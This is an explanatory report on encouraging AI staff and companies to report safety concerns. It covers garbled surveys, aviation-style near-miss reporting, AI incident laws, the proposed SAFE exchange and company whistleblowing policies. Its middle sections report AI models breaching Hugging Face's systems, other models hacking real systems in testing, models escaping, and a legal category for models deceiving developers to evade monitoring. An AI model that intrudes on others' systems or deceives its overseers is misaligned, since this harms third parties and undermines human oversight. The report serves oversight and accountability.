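That is about 74 records, of which 18 are real and 56 come from the system. The company knows g, so it can recover the reporting rate:

estimate = (r − g) / (1 − g) = (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 6%

The standard error is

√(r(1 − r)/n) / (1 − g)

or 3.1 points for 300 engineers. The company can tell that the problem affects far fewer than a fifth of them, but can barely distinguish 6% from zero. With 40 engineers the standard error is 8.5 points, too large for the estimate to be of any use. The company would expect about ten "yes" records if 6% had something to report and eight if nobody did, while chance alone typically moves the count by two or three.

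The system can avoid much of this noise by choosing in advance exactly 60 of the 300 records that will read "yes" whatever the person answers, instead of giving each "no" its own one-in-five chance of changing. Boudreau and colleagues call this blocked garbling and used a version of it in Bangladesh. It removes the uncertainty about how many records the system has set to "yes". The table gives the standard error for both methods. The standard error is smaller when the company surveys everyone in the group it wants to know about, because there is then no sampling error.

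| How the system adds "yes" records | Who answers | 300 engineers | 40 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chance for each "no" | A sample of a larger workforce | 3.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Separate chance for each "no" | Everyone in the group | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Exactly one record in five | A sample of a larger workforce | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Exactly one record in five | Everyone in the group | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |

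The last row makes a survey of 40 people look feasible, but fixing the number of records that are automatically set to "yes" weakens the protection. If exactly one record in a team of five is chosen in advance to be set to "yes", two "yes" records prove that somebody complained, and each of those two people is at least 50% likely to have done so. Where leaks and retaliation are a serious danger, Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving each answer a separate chance of being set to "yes".

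Even that version gives little protection to the four people who had access to the deleted test. Hard garbling never changes a "yes" to a "no", so anyone recorded as "no" must have answered "no". Suppose the manager obtains the file and is sure that exactly one of the four complained. Each of the other three has an 80% chance of a "no" record, so there is a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that the only "yes" belongs to the person who complained.

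A higher garbling rate would hide that person better but make the estimate noisier. It is usually better to ask about a whole year and several kinds of conduct at once, as the Bangladesh survey did, and to publish results only for groups of several hundred. A small laboratory could join a survey that an outside body runs across several companies.

### Acting on a garbled record

A company that stores names with garbled answers will be tempted to follow up on the "yes" records. In the example, the system created three out of four of those records, so any response must be fair to people nobody complained about. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the Bangladesh researchers, suggests a training seminar or a more thorough annual review for a manager linked to a garbled complaint. Firing the manager would require further investigation.

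VoxDev also suggests moving the worker to a new team. That seems riskier, because colleagues will notice the move, and most of the people moved would have reported nothing.

An AI company could rerun a random selection of safety tests across the department, or require a second person to approve any change to a recorded result. It should not ask the 74 engineers with "yes" records what they saw. The 56 who reported nothing could say so truthfully, but the other 18 would have to lie or reveal that they had made a report. The company should explain the garbling to everyone before the survey, including managers, because a manager who thinks every recorded "yes" is a real report may retaliate against people who said "no".

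In the Bangladesh experiment, a complaint only changed the totals that senior managers saw, so the experiment doesn't show how people report when complaints have consequences. Boudreau and colleagues draw on earlier theory by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who recommend starting with mild consequences and enough garbling that people are willing to complain, then gradually making the consequences more serious while keeping the garbling the same. More serious consequences may also encourage false complaints. A worker gains little by sending an innocent supervisor to a seminar, but might gain a lot if complaints counted against the supervisor's promotion.

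### From garment workers to AI staff

An AI company can't assume it would see increases in reporting like those in Bangladesh. The garment workers were reporting what a supervisor had done to them, whereas an engineer who saw a colleague delete a test is a witness. Boudreau and colleagues did not study witnesses, and they note that witnesses run the same risk of retaliation as victims but may benefit less from reporting.

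The garment workers also feared their supervisors, while the senior managers had asked for the survey and received its results. An engineer may fear the senior managers themselves. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) points out that most OpenAI staff work under contracts the company can end at any time.

Hard garbling also requires employees to believe that the system changes the answers and keeps no copy of the originals. Engineers know how easily software can log what someone typed, so an outside organisation should run the survey and let staff or an auditor inspect the code. Where employees lack that trust, Boudreau and colleagues say randomised response may be the better choice, because respondents control the coin themselves. Engineers would probably understand the explanation more easily than workers who averaged under seven years of schooling, but they would also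 be quicker to work out what a leaked "yes" reveals.

### What surveys of AI workers show

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In the survey, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

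According to the headline, these workers stayed silent on safety, but the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. Someone who once let a colleague's inflated accuracy figure pass would count. As Mousicos reports it, the question also has no time limit and covers only meetings, so an engineer who said nothing there but wrote to the manager an hour later would count too.

How far the 82% can be trusted depends on how many people answered, how the agency recruited them and whom it counted as an AI worker. People who have stayed silent may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If they were three times as likely as others to take part, a true figure of 60% would come out as 82%. The survey is reasonable evidence that some AI workers hold back and that they worry about money as well as reputation, but it can't show how common silence is at the companies building the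 most advanced models.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, has approached those companies' staff directly. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, draws on interviews and an anonymous survey to report that many insiders don't know about, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI gives no percentages or sample size, so these accounts are more useful for writing survey questions than for estimating how common these problems are.

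This kind of research can meet resistance. The Information reported that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

AIWI has also designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they know of. Every question is optional, including which company they work for. AIWI advises them to use a personal device and network, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. It also promises not to rank companies, so employees have less reason to make their own look good or bad.

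An anonymous survey has to keep out people who don't work at these companies. AIWI plans to do this by choosing how it recruits, asking questions only insiders could answer, and checking for contradictory responses. It also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises "no metadata collection". The metadata may be something harmless, such as how long people take, but a frightened engineer could reasonably stop reading there. AIWI should say exactly what it records.

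Even with that fixed, respondents will be volunteers, and many will probably already have a concern. AIWI could reduce this problem by asking a cooperating company to invite a random sample of its staff through a shared link, and publishing the response rate with the results.

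## Collecting near-misses from staff and companies

Fixing a problem, unlike counting it, takes a report of a particular case, preferably one that has not yet hurt anyone.

People who want AI companies to share their near-misses often propose copying American aviation's reporting system, which was created after a crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),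 which regulates American aviation, agreed to fund a reporting system run by NASA. It opened in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

### One pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes filing a report about a flight in California that clipped a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nothing came of it, but the next pilot to mishear that instruction might fly into the path of another aircraft.

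Anyone involved in aviation, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, can file a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The form takes about half an hour to fill in. Reports go to NASA because it can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, as the FAA can, or fire them, as an airline can.

NASA knows at first who filed a report, so its analysts can call the reporter with questions. It then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. An analyst removes everything else that could directly or indirectly identify the reporter. After that, NASA can find the report only by a number that can't be traced to the reporter, according to the *Supporting Statement* it filed in 2025 to renew permission for the forms. The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous later. Boston College still had its interviewees'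 names when it was subpoenaed, but NASA will no longer have the reporter's name if it is subpoenaed a few months after a report.

The FAA gives the pilot two further protections. First, a regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish the pilot. Second, a policy called Advisory Circular 00-46F applies when the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, such as from the controller who watched it on radar. The FAA can then still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

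This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the reporter's name.

The value of the immunity depends on how likely the FAA is to find out anyway. Suppose a violation normally brings a 60-day suspension. If the FAA has a 50% chance of learning about it without the report, filing saves the pilot 30 days of suspension on average. If the chance is 1%, filing saves less than a day. Many pilots are in the first position because radar and controllers can detect their violations. If an engineer's mistake appears only in an AI company's internal logs, and the regulator can't see those logs, the same immunity would give the engineer little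 reason to report.

### What NASA does with the reports

NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of those, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, flight attendants 15%, and controllers and mechanics about 3% each.

When a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It issued 36 alerts that February and has issued more than 8,150 since 1976. It also publishes selected reports, without names, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports, so an entry is one person's account.

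Most aviation reports now reach NASA through airlines, which collect them on their own forms and forward them. NASA expected about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports in a year, or 85%, to arrive this way. So airline staff will report through an employer under the right conditions. Wei and Heim note that labour unions help run one of the FAA's voluntary programmes for airline staff. Unions barely exist in the AI industry, so an AI company that copied the airlines' forms would lack one of the things that may make employees trust such forms.

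The system is cheap. NASA puts the contract for processing reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per aviation report.

### What happens when reporting carries no punishment

Removing punishment helps only if people recognise that they have something to report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff did not consider about 60% of all the harmful events reportable. About another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Even if fear explained all of those lapses, removing it would have raised the share captured only to about 39%.

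Wildlife collisions, 91% of which reach the FAA, are easier to recognise than the hospital events, and nobody blames the pilot. AI incidents can be more like the hospital events, because an engineer may mistake a strange result for an ordinary bug.

In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that aviation staff could report mistakes in confidence and without punishment. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, then received 40 to 50 reports of aircraft flying too close together in a year, compared with about 15 the year before. Such events are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers were probably reporting more of them. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase.

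American railroads show how the aviation model can fail. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for rail workers on behalf of the rail regulator, but only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, according to a government audit that Wei and Heim cite. Some members later left because they thought the system was ineffective. NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation.

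One likely reason is that the FAA grants pilots immunity whichever airline they work for, while rail workers get it only if their railroad signs an agreement with the regulator. Workers at a railroad that doesn't sign have no protection. A reporting system for AI engineers that depended on each company's consent would have the same weakness, and the companies whose staff were most afraid might be the least willing to sign.

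### Less fear or more accountability

Wei and Heim use seven design choices to describe reporting systems in nine industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. One choice is whether the system collects safety, rights or security incidents. This mostly affects who can safely see a report, since details of a security flaw could help an attacker. The other six affect how afraid people will be to report and whether anyone will be held accountable for the event.

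| Design choice | Reduces fear | Increases accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from mistakes | Establishing who was responsible |
| Reporter and recipient | Staff report to a body that cannot punish them | Companies or members of the public report to a regulator |
| How far the harm went | Near-misses | Events that hurt someone |
| Enforcement | Voluntary reporting | A legal duty, with penalties |
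| Identity | The recipient removes the name or never has it | The recipient knows the name and can investigate |
| What follows | Shared lessons | Audits, fines or public disclosure |

Mandatory reporting can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

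A legal duty to report applies even to companies that don't want to report, but they will read its wording closely. The law therefore has to describe the event precisely enough that a company can't argue its way out, which is hard for near-misses. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-misses.

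Regulators may not want to hear bad news either, because many reports can make them look ineffective. This is another reason to have a body other than the regulator collect near-miss reports, as NASA does in aviation.

### What the law makes AI companies report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all written such a duty into law. The American laws use the term "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 defines it as one of four events:

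- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
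- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. In Europe, the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for meeting the Act's general duty.

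| | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

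These laws barely cover near-misses. The first three types of event that companies must report in California require actual harm, so a company whose model weights are stolen has nothing to report under the first until someone is hurt. Only the fourth can apply when nobody has been harmed. The EU's definition of a serious incident also covers only events that lead to harm.

California keeps the reports secret by exempting them from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, it will publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. EU officials must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but other developers will learn much less from an annual summary than pilots learn from NASA's published accounts. SB 53 does not offer immunity in return for a report. Large developers face fines of up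 to $1 million for failing to file one, and the law separately protects some employees who raise concerns.

In the Carnegie report on SB 53, Ziosi and twelve co-authors list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. Adding near-misses would give the state much more to sort. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, ten harmful AI incidents a year would come with 3,000 near-misses. NASA screens about three times that many reports every month, so the volume would be manageable if the state paid for expert staff.

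### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and when

The dates below for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models come mostly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The models compromise part of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has found and stopped the intrusion, announces it and says it has told law enforcement. It does not know who was responsible. |
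| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 31 | Anthropic discloses separate incidents involving its own models. |
| Late August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for eight of those days, and it told Hugging Face a day after noticing. Legal deadlines run from discovery, so even New York's 72-hour limit would not have made OpenAI act sooner.

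The longer delay came before the breach, when staff noticed and investigated unusual activity more than once over several weeks. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance at the time, and that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Those signals were near-misses that SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report, and they were not escalated far enough within the company either.

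OpenAI took another five weeks to publish a full account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure on the company to explain itself sooner. OpenAI replied that it first had to finish a review with outside advisers and its board's safety committee. It was also unclear that week whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked.

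LawAI, a research institute, wrote that it "seems far from clear" whether any American reporting law applied to the Hugging Face breach, although California has since said that the breach fell below its threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to a gap in Europe's AI Act, whose duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the breach, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype, also took part.

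The Hugging Face breach is a weak test of voluntary disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced it and gone to the police, and OpenAI could expect investigators to trace it. The German wiki incident is a better test, since the public didn't know about it, and OpenAI stayed silent for weeks. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach under its usual procedure for security incidents. The public heard about the breach promptly. A company that decides for itself what counts as an incident can delay bad news without breaking any rule.

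Disclosure may also encourage other companies to look for problems. Within weeks of the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, says Anthropic did not check its own logs until OpenAI's announcement.

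### A voluntary exchange for companies

On August 4, 2026, a coalition of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would routinely collect reports of AI security incidents and near-misses in confidence, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to the draft. In September, the coalition's website still listed the proposal as a request for comments.

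Companies would choose whether to join, but members would then have to report. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company could not excuse itself by saying that its model believed it was in a simulation. Reportable events include a model's unauthorised access to someone else's system, a leak of confidential information and certain near-misses. Members would meet these deadlines:

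| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Near-misses may be the most useful reports to collect. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that companies never publish cases in which an AI agent probes a boundary and fails, although others running similar systems need to know about them.

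SAFE's supporters cite NASA's system as their model, but NASA's system takes reports from individuals, while SAFE would take them mainly from organisations. NASA's system excludes flight accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analysing them. SAFE's members would also preserve prompts, records of what agents did, and the identities and credentials involved. That evidence would help investigators, but it could reveal which engineer set up a failed test. A company might therefore report to SAFE in confidence and still discipline the engineer.

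Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Under the draft, no single vendor would control the findings, but governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers" and no international public institution would have a role. Accascina's article in CircleID proposes that public bodies help define incidents and distribute the lessons, though Accascina doesn't want governments to run SAFE or read confidential reports. SAFE would publish the lessons by default, and the company involved could correct errors but not decide alone what to withhold.

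This would make SAFE more legitimate, but it would not give companies a neutral recipient. OpenAI would still be reporting to an exchange that Hugging Face helped design, alongside companies that compete with it. A public body with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, would remove that problem.

The other dispute is about immunity. SAFE offers none, and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* warns that people suing a company could demand the evidence it had preserved for SAFE. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that companies want to share anyway and that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but Nvidia helped write the proposal, and agreeing with a draft is much easier than handing over evidence of a breach.

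Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after a summer of escaped models. Flores also notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without its pilot's report, whereas nobody outside an AI company can monitor its models in a comparable way. Accascina agrees, but replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That record will still have gaps wherever a company sees more risk than benefit in reporting.

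Aviation suggests a narrower form of immunity that may be easier to defend. The FAA forgives inadvertent mistakes by individuals, and only when there was no accident. Lawmakers could likewise promise not to penalise companies for near-misses they report promptly, while leaving them fully liable for breaches like the one at Hugging Face. They could also keep the report itself out of lawsuits but let victims obtain the original logs, as the law does for patient safety reports. Neither promise would help a frightened engineer unless it also stopped the company from punishing the staff involved.

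Even with these changes, SAFE would need the largest developers to join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the draft appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). If SAFE had existed in July with the same members, Hugging Face could have reported the breach but could not have said whose models were responsible.

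## Setting up a channel for employees' safety concerns

A company can tell a regulator or an exchange like SAFE only what its own staff have told it. A separate channel gives engineers another way to raise a concern when early signs of trouble are reported but don't reach the top of the company, as happened before the Hugging Face breach, or when their manager is the problem.

### Who may report, and about what

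OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (revised January 2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It covers former employees, who no longer risk dismissal, only in an appendix for the European Union.

Deciding which subjects the channel should cover is harder, because many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI treated breaches of safety rules as misconduct but referred concerns about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. The 2026 version adds a category for "AI safety concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak safeguards and gaps in testing before a launch.

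OpenAI investigates misconduct by gathering documents and interviewing people. For a safety concern, it instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation". A report from the engineer who saw a colleague delete a failed test could go through either process, since deliberately breaking a safety policy is misconduct and a gap in testing is a safety concern. A good form would let the engineer describe what happened, and the recipient would then explain which process applies and why.

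Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing and securing powerful models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Other policies, then unpublished, dealt with illegal conduct. Employees therefore need some idea of which rule was broken to know where to report the breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions two other routes for safety matters, an emergency alert system and a forum for suggestions, but describes only the channel for scaling policy breaches as anonymous.

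### Who receives the report

In December 2025 Transformer criticised OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if an employee who reported a concern sued. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the compliance team manages the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports, and tracks each concern. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes this as only a partial solution, because the policy doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from lawyers, personnel staff and executives.

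The change does not remove another conflict. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes leaking to the media and taking documents out of its computer systems, and compliance is one of the teams that investigate misconduct. An engineer who copied a test record as evidence would be raising the concern with a team that might investigate the copying. The policy makes an exception where the law protects taking documents, but few engineers could judge whether it applied to them. After the 2026 dismissals, which OpenAI attributed to the handling of sensitive information, many would probably not take the risk. A company could reduce this fear by having different people receive safety concerns and investigate misconduct.

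Anthropic sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when it published the policy. An officer like Kaplan can understand a technical complaint quickly but is also in charge of the rules the company may have broken. An independent recipient who can consult engineers without naming the reporter would avoid this conflict of interest, though in a small team even the questions may reveal who made the report.

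### How technical anonymity fails

OpenAI tells staff that it has no access to metadata that could identify people who report anonymously through the Integrity Line. Even if this is true, an employer has other ways to identify them.

According to TIME, companies install monitoring software on employees' phones and computers and use AI to look for unusual behaviour. Psst's *Safe*, the entry page of a service for whistleblowers in technology and government, warns people using a work device or network that their employer may already have logged their visit. A reporting form should therefore have a public address that staff can open at home, as the Integrity Line does.

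Access logs can also help a manager work out who made a report. Suppose someone anonymously reports that a failed test has disappeared from a shared folder, and quotes a remark from a meeting. Forty people can open the folder, but the log shows that only nine did so in the previous two weeks, and three of those were at the meeting. The manager has narrowed the search to three people without touching the reporting system. Reopening the folder to collect more evidence makes the log more revealing.

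Writing style can also help identify a reporter. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) found that software could match anonymous blog posts to the right author out of 100,000 more than 20% of the time. An AI company has far fewer possible authors to consider and may have years of their messages, although a short report gives it less text to compare. Reporters could disguise their style by rewriting the text with a chatbot their employer doesn't run.

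A fact that only a few people knew can reveal who made the report, and it is the hardest clue to remove. The recipient can at least avoid drawing attention to it. If the report is about a missing test, for example, an investigator could request the records of every test that quarter instead of asking the team for that one, and could circulate a summary instead of the report. If only one person could have known the fact, the recipient should tell the reporter and let them decide whether to proceed.

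A company can also forbid managers to try to find out who made a report. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy is stronger in other respects, but its main text omits this ban.

### Asking questions of an anonymous reporter

A two-way anonymous mailbox lets the recipient of a report ask questions without learning who sent it. After submitting a report, the employee receives a random code or password, which they use to return to the mailbox, read the recipient's questions and answer them. Neither side needs the other's email address. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer anonymous reporting of this kind.

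An employee reporting the deleted test might at first write only that "a safety result is missing". The recipient could use the mailbox to ask which model the result concerned, whether a backup exists and who else might know. Without the mailbox, the investigation would probably end after the first message, since OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report.

The mailbox works only if the reporter comes back. A reporter who loses the code usually has to start again, and a frightened one may never return to read the follow-up questions. The form can help by giving a date when a reply will be waiting. Every answer also adds detail that could identify the reporter, so the recipient should first ask for facts that many people could know, and explain why any riskier question is necessary.

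### When the subject is a senior executive

An engineer who thinks the chief executive ordered the deletion needs to know that the chief executive will not choose the investigator. OpenAI says it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report and may notify the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. It may also take a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In both cases, company staff decide whether to tell the board. AIWI points out that the policy has no separate process for reports about senior leaders, although California's SB 53 requires one.

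At Anthropic, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is the chief executive's sister, so an employee with a complaint about the chief executive might want to go to someone else.

*Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In it, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Employees cannot check this from a survey answer. A company's claim would be more convincing if its reporting form asked whether a report concerned an executive and, if so, sent it straight to an outside lawyer who worked for the independent directors.

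### When the reporter hears back

An engineer who reports a concern and hears nothing back can't tell whether the company is investigating it or ignoring it. OpenAI's 2024 policy offered only the possibility of feedback, case by case, to people who gave their names. In 2026, the company set a target of acknowledging reports within two business days and promised an update within 30 days unless there were extenuating circumstances.

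AIWI welcomes these deadlines, but they appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when its review has ended, but doesn't say how long the review may take. AIWI also notes that SB 53 requires monthly updates during an investigation, which the policy doesn't promise.

Of the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question about deadlines for handling reports, two said they had none. Another said it acknowledged reports within a week, gave updates within 30 days and finished within 90, and that staff could go to the board or regulators if it missed these deadlines. Yet the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave none of the eight companies it scored any credit for promising to acknowledge reports within seven days or for letting people appeal the outcome of their reports.

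Without an appeal, the recipient's first decision is usually final. A company could let the reporter ask a board committee to review the decision, and require the recipient to explain it in enough detail for the reporter to dispute it.

### What OpenAI changed after the evaluation

AIWI worked with specialists in whistleblowing law and management to evaluate OpenAI's 2024 policy, and sent the company 13 recommendations. The 2026 version is 13 pages long, up from three, and AIWI judges that it at least partly meets eight of the recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the evaluation arrived, so the improvements may not be due to AIWI's advice.

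AIWI's list of remaining gaps includes the lack of an appeal process and of any published measure of how well the channel works. Outside the EU appendix, the policy also doesn't require OpenAI to get reporters' consent before sharing information that could identify them. AIWI adds that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice. But frightened employees have to decide whether to report based on what the company has put in writing.

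In January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their full whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI. Two months earlier, before the new policies at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute had scored Google slightly above those two companies, at 4.9 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Anthropic. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

### When a concern leaves the company

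Under OpenAI's revised policy, staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. The policy names several authorities, including California's attorney general for breaches of SB 53. Staff are not free to tell everyone, though, and in its announcement of the policy (2026), OpenAI says confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

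An employee's report may also start the 15 days the company has to report an incident to California, since the company could hardly argue that it hadn't discovered the incident when its compliance team had received a full description. The person who reads the reports therefore needs to know the legal thresholds and be able to alert whoever files with the state.

In Europe, employees can go directly to the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its reporting tool opened in November 2025 and accepts documents and reports in any official EU language. People can stay anonymous while they answer questions and follow the progress of their report, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to an AI provider, and *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists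 employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Ordinary users have to use a different form and give their name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says the invitation applies to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. The office can already act on breaches of data-security, privacy, hacking and fraud laws without waiting for the RAISE Act. In November it set up a unit to protect New Yorkers from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

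The New York Attorney General's whistleblower portal dates from October 2019. Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, explain that users had to download Tor, software that hides where an internet connection comes from, and received a code for further messages. Tor protects against someone trying to trace the report from the portal, but it doesn't help an engineer who installs it on a work laptop, where the installation may attract attention. Cadwalader warned in *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* (2019) that people close to the events might still recognise the source from the information in the complaint.

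| Channel | Who may report | About what | Who receives it | If a senior leader is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Staff and contractors | Misconduct; other concerns go to the team responsible | Managers, personnel staff, lawyers or the hotline | Some categories go to the audit committee |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Staff and contractors; more people in the EU | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | As in 2024, plus the compliance team, which runs the hotline | A check for conflicts; staff may alert the board |
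| Anthropic, 2025 | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | The president handles reports about that officer |
| EU AI Office | People professionally connected to an AI provider | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office | The recipient is outside the company |
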